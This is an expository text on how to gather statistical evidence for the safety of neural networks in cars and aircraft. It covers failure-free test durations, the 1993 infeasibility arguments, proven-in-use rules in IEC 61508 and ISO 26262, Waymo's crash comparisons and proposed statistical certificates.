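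A limit on the car's operating domain is most useful when engineers can enforce it without relying on the network. A map shows whether a road is a freeway, and a weather service can warn of heavy rain. "Freeways without closed lanes" would be a much weaker limit, because enforcing it may depend on the network detecting the closure.

Limits on a system's operating conditions also have to exclude the relevant hazards. Uber's car in Tempe was on an 11.2-mile loop that the company had mapped in advance. Uber prohibited speeds above 45 mph and driving in heavy rain or snow. These conditions were narrow by most standards, but people could still cross the road at any point.

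Field monitoring can reveal some hazards that were not listed in advance. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a Waymo car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus in September 2025, then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo found the event through field monitoring and later recalled the software.

The benefit of monitoring depends on how the dangers are distributed. A condition that arises once in 1,000 trips would turn up about 50 times in 50,000 trips, and attentive engineers would almost certainly notice it. Suppose instead that there are 1,000 dangerous conditions, each arising once in a million trips. Together they arise as often as the single common condition, but after 50,000 trips the engineers would have seen only about 49 of them. Even if they fixed those 49 perfectly, 95 per cent of the risk would remain.

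Engineers can estimate how much is left from the conditions they have met only once, using a method due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good:

chance that the next trip brings a new condition ≈ conditions seen exactly once ÷ number of trips

In this example, they would expect to see about 48 conditions exactly once. Dividing by 50,000 gives a little under one in 1,000, which is correct. If most dangers were common, few conditions would appear only once, and the estimate would be close to zero. The method therefore helps put a number on the remaining risk, which ISO 21448 requires to be acceptable, even though nobody can name the conditions behind it.

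The estimate assumes that monitoring detects each new condition, which is easy after a collision but much harder when a car fails to detect a pedestrian who steps out of the way. It also assumes that the cars and their surroundings stay the same. The school bus recall covers only software from the 20 August 2025 release up to the 5 November release, which suggests that an update introduced the fault. After such an update, engineers have to retest the conditions on their "known safe" list, because some may no longer be safe.

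## Can operating statistics supply the missing evidence?

Field monitoring can quantify the risk from hazards that nobody has identified. Some engineers would go further and judge the network itself statistically, by running it in its conditions of use, counting its failures and accepting it if its failure rate is low enough. They would then not need a requirement for each weight or a complete list of hazards.

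Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues that only statistics can establish how well a learned system works. Such a system will always make some mistakes, so one wrong answer doesn't prove it defective, and engineers can't repair that one answer in the weights. The claim is too strong for networks whose inputs engineers can check one by one, as in a Safety Net, but it describes perception networks well. The main difficulty is the time that collecting the statistics takes.

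### How long a failure-free test has to last

Suppose a program fails with probability *p* on each input and receives *K* inputs an hour. If the failures are independent,

chance of no failure in *t* hours = (1 − *p*)ᴷᵗ ≈ e⁻ʳᵗ, where *r* = *Kp* is the failure rate per hour

Engineers want to show, with confidence *C*, that the rate is below *r*. If the true rate were *r* or higher, the program would survive *t* hours without failing with a probability of at most e⁻ʳᵗ. They therefore have to run it until this probability falls to 1 − *C*:

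*t* = −ln(1 − *C*) ÷ *r*

The numerator is about 3.0 at 95 per cent confidence, which gives the 3/*n* rule, and about 4.6 at 99 per cent. The table applies the formula to aviation's limits at 99 per cent confidence. The last column assumes Rushby's fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year.

| Level | Limit per flight hour | Hours without a failure | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
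| A | 10⁻⁹ | 4.6 billion | 15,000 years |
| B | 10⁻⁷ | 46 million | 150 years |
| C | 10⁻⁵ | 460,000 | 18 months |
| D | 10⁻³ | 4,600 | 6 days |

A single failure during the level A test would raise the requirement from 4.6 to 6.6 billion hours. The failure limits also apply to a whole aircraft system, so a network allowed only a share of those failures needs a longer test. Statistics could still provide real evidence at level D and perhaps at level C, but level A requires too many hours of testing.

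### The objection of 1993

Two papers made this argument about ordinary software long before anyone tried to certify a neural network. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. At that failure rate, testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

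They also considered fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the falling failure rate. For one experimental program, the extrapolation implied that testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the rest cause failures so rarely that testers wait longer and longer for smaller improvements. In a command and control system they analysed, nearly 12 times as much testing multiplied the average time between failures by less than four.

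Extrapolation of this kind also assumes that every fix works. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make a program worse by an unlimited amount, and that the only apparent way to rule this out is another long run without failures. Retraining a network carries the same risk.

Redundancy doesn't remove the need for the long test either. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of the same program on a million test inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. If two versions fail together only once in ten million hours, a 100-year test will probably miss it.

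Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely have to act and that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to about 16 months. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case.

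The cargo-fire network might be such an exception for missed fires. Engineers would need about 4,600 test fires with no misses to show that it misses fewer than one fire in 1,000. They could run the recorded images in minutes, but they would first have to stage or simulate the fires and show that these fires resemble real ones. False alarms are different, because the network could raise one at any moment of a flight.

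Some engineers have used the 1993 argument to defend DO-178B's reliance on evidence of correctness. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reject that conclusion. They argue that a calculation that reveals weak grounds for confidence is useful, and that following good practice does not guarantee an extremely low failure rate. They also say they did not set one numerical limit for all software. Faster computers now allow much longer simulated tests, so the doubts shift to other matters, such as whether the program that checks the test results is reliable.

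### What "proven in use" means in the standards

IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 allow developers to use a component's service record as evidence, under the name "proven in use". *Against Software Reliability?*, a blog post by a safety engineer, explains that Annex D of IEC 61508-7 gives a method for calculating how much evidence such a record provides. The annex treats failures as outcomes of independent trials for systems that act only on demand, and as random events in time for systems that act continuously. The exposure formula relies on the same assumptions. In the blogger's experience, few people use the annex, and its preconditions can be hard to satisfy.

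For a continuously operating function, SIL 3 allows fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour. Demonstrating that rate with 99 per cent confidence takes 46 million hours of operation without a failure, compared with 460,000 hours for SIL 1. The hours count only if the earlier conditions of use resemble the new ones and the operators would have noticed a failure.

ISO 26262 is stricter at its highest level, ASIL D, for which Schildbach reports a limit of one incident in 10⁹ hours. By the formula, showing with 95 per cent confidence that a network meets this limit takes 3 billion hours without an incident. A million cars each driven 300 hours a year would accumulate those hours in ten years, so a network in a popular car could in principle provide this evidence. But its maker would have to leave the weights unchanged for the whole decade, and some failures might go unrecorded, because a driver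 who brakes for a pedestrian may never learn that the network had failed to detect the pedestrian.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Driving is easier to test than flying because human drivers set a much lower standard. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the formula to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show at 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive

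3.0 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need over 12 years.

Waymo has almost covered that distance, reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas through June 2026. It compares its crashes with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts below are calculated from its published rates and reductions.

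| Outcome | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | about 180 | about 1,020 | 82% |
| Crash with an airbag deployment | about 80 | about 437 | 82% |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Crash with an injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |

With some 180 injury crashes, the statistical uncertainty in Waymo's rate is about 15 per cent either way, far too little for chance to explain a fivefold difference. The comparison with human drivers is a larger source of doubt. People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury figure to allow for an estimated 32 per cent that go unreported. Without that correction, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be about 74 per cent lower than the human rate.

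Serious injuries are rarer, but three crashes against an estimated 58 for human drivers is also strong evidence. If that estimate is right, the true reduction is at least 87 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

Deaths are too rare to support a similar conclusion. Even a record with no deaths in 271.3 million miles would show only that the rate is below 1.10 per 100 million, almost exactly the human figure. One death would raise the required distance from 275 to about 435 million miles. The comparison is also imperfect because the human figure covers every kind of American road, while Waymo compares itself with human driving on surface streets only.

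The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police than human drivers did. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's rate amounts to only about 64 crashes. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, which is very close to Waymo's own result.

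The two analyses agree less well on individual cities. San Francisco has the largest reduction in injury crashes in Waymo's data, at 90 per cent, but the IIHS found only 35 per cent fewer crashes there and 76 per cent fewer in Phoenix. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human one, though the sample was small. The studies count different kinds of crash, so they can both be right. But Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate also varies widely, from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The estimate gives more weight to the parts of a city where Waymo drives most, which is reasonable, but the reported advantage depends heavily on this adjustment.

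The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes two further limits of the IIHS study. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study period, and freeways account for 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes. The cars also often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. But empty seats can't explain the 93 per cent fall in crashes that injure pedestrians.

The exclusion of freeways matters more, because a comparison of surface streets leaves out Waymo's entries into closed freeway lanes. Nobody was hurt in those incidents, so they would not have raised an injury rate even if freeways had been included. Crash rates omit near misses, even those that reveal a serious weakness.

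Waymo also changed its software while driving these miles, so the figures average many versions. Suppose the current version had driven a tenth of the miles, about 27 million. Human drivers would have had about 100 injury crashes over that distance, enough for a useful comparison, but only about six serious ones and 0.3 deaths. An operator can therefore compare a new release's injury crash rate with that of human drivers fairly quickly, but evidence about deaths has to come mostly from older versions.

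All these figures describe a complete service, including its sensors, maps, conventional code and remote staff. They are good evidence that the service causes fewer injuries than human drivers do on the streets where it operates. But an ASIL requirement for a network inside the car concerns that network's own failure rate, which these figures do not establish. At an average of 20 mph, 271.3 million miles is under 14 million hours, less than half a per cent of the hours needed to demonstrate ISO 26262's figure for ASIL D.

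### How earlier evidence can shorten a test

The exposure formula ignores everything engineers know before the test begins. Littlewood and Strigini include that knowledge by treating the unknown failure rate as a matter of belief, which the test then updates. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another *t* hours is

((*b* + *t*₀) ÷ (*b* + *t*₀ + *t*))ᵃ

where *a* and *b* describe the prior belief. Someone who starts with no relevant knowledge has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. After 1,000 hours without a failure, this person should give even odds that the program will survive another 1,000.

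If *a* stays at 1, *b* works like a number of failure-free hours that the engineers credit to the program before the test. For the program to have even odds of surviving another million hours after a 1,000-hour test, *b* must be 999,000. Nearly all the engineers' confidence then comes from their prior belief, because the test supplies only 0.1 per cent of the total failure-free hours.

A good record with similar products is one source of such a belief, but it gives limited support. Another formula in the same paper gives a probability of 11/12 that a company's next product will meet its target, if its last ten products all did and the company has no other evidence.

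Assessors can also find it hard to justify a full set of beliefs about every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference asks them for less. They state only what they can defend, and the calculation assumes the worst about the rest. Suppose they have confidence θ that the program will never fail. In the worst case, all the remaining doubt falls on rates barely above the limit *r*, where a failure-free run is least informative. Then

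confidence in a rate below *r* after *t* failure-free hours = θ ÷ (θ + (1 − θ)e⁻ʳᵗ)

| Prior confidence that the program will never fail | Failure-free hours for 99% confidence in a rate below 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4.6 billion |
| 90% | 2.4 billion |
| 98% | 0.7 billion |
| 99% | none |

Prior evidence can greatly reduce the testing needed, but the test remains impossibly long unless the assessors are already almost as confident as they need to be. What they are confident about also matters. If they can say only that they are 90 per cent sure the failure rate is no higher than the limit, no amount of failure-free running will raise their confidence, because in the worst case all of that 90 per cent probability lies exactly at the limit.

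Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that good development practice is best seen as evidence that software is perfect, which echoes Rushby's suggestion about DO-178B. This helps with the code that runs a network and with a Safety Net whose every answer engineers have checked, but not with a network known to miss some pedestrians, because such a network has zero probability of being perfect. The developers could still argue that the surrounding system will prevent every miss from causing an accident, but they would need evidence about that system.

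### A statistical certificate for a network

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, proposed a certificate in April that does not require access to a network's weights. A public authority first sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances the network must withstand, such as glare or a scratched lens. The developer then tests the network as follows:

1. Choose images at random that the network classifies correctly, for example images of pedestrians.
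2. Make many randomly disturbed copies of each one, within the agreed range.
3. Record the highest score the network gives to any wrong answer for each copy.
4. Check whether these scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, if necessary after a mathematical transformation.
5. Use the fitted curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would score high enough to count as a failure.
6. Average the results over all the images and add a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

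The developer can use the fitted curve to estimate failures too rare to appear in the sample. On collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, the estimates were within 1 per cent of exact results and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

Levy and Perl then outline a certificate for an automatic braking system with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. They present no measurements for it, and the method as described could not meet that limit. An error of 1 percentage point is ten million times larger than 10⁻⁹. On a normal curve, a probability of 10⁻⁹ lies six standard deviations from the average, where a sample of a few thousand copies contains no data, so the answer would depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. The margin in step 6 is a further obstacle. To reduce it to 10⁻⁹ at 99 per cent confidence, the developer needs

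*n* = ln(100) ÷ (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images

Testing at a million images a second would take about 73,000 years. The developer would also need a way to convert between the limit, which is a rate per hour, and the test result, which is a probability per disturbed image.

Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores are sometimes not normally distributed, that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, and that the certificate doesn't cover unfamiliar inputs. The choice of starting images adds another gap, because if the network fails to recognise a person in a wheelchair in the original image, the test leaves that image out.

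They separate two decisions, which is more useful than the number itself. Before anyone measures the network, the authority has to state publicly how many failures it will accept. The developer can then repeat the same test after every update. At a limit of 1 per cent, only about 23,000 images would be needed to shrink the margin to that size.

### Test cases in their natural proportions

Wiesbrock's proposal, from September, addresses the choice of test images. In his example, a network recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94 per cent accuracy, and one who reverses the numbers measures 86 per cent. In Germany, which has about three dogs for every four cats, the right figure is 90.7 per cent. Both testers worked correctly, but their samples didn't match the mix of cats and dogs where the network would be used.

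Wiesbrock attaches probabilities to a structured description of the operational design domain. Engineers divide the domain into classes, such as kinds of weather and track, and estimate how often each occurs. They also describe how the conditions depend on one another, for example that high-speed lines have gentler curves. An algorithm combines this information into one probability model and draws test cases from it. Wiesbrock demonstrates the method for automatic trains, with track shapes, road crossings, signals and weather, but does not use the model to measure a network's failure rate.

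The model gives testers a rule for when to stop. Suppose the requirement is at most one failure in 100 cases, the network fails once in 200, and the testers accept a 5 per cent risk of wrongly passing the network and the same risk of wrongly rejecting it. They need about 3,100 cases by Wiesbrock's formula. If the requirement is at most one missed person in a million cases and the network again fails half as often as allowed, they need about 32 million. Wiesbrock therefore recommends testing in simulation, which requires evidence that the network behaves the same way on simulated and real images.

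The result also depends on the estimated probability of each operating condition. Suppose a network misses 0.1 per cent of obstacles in clear weather and 5 per cent in fog. If the engineers assume fog 1 per cent of the time and it occurs 2 per cent of the time, the true miss rate is a third higher than the tests indicate. Running more tests drawn from the same model of operating conditions will not reveal the error. Engineers can check the frequency of fog against weather records, but they cannot check the frequency of a condition missing from the model.

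Even a correct average can hide an unacceptable failure rate for one group. Wiesbrock imagines a detector that misses people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin once in 50 million. If both groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, which meets the assumed requirement. He concludes that the detector has to meet the requirement for each group separately.
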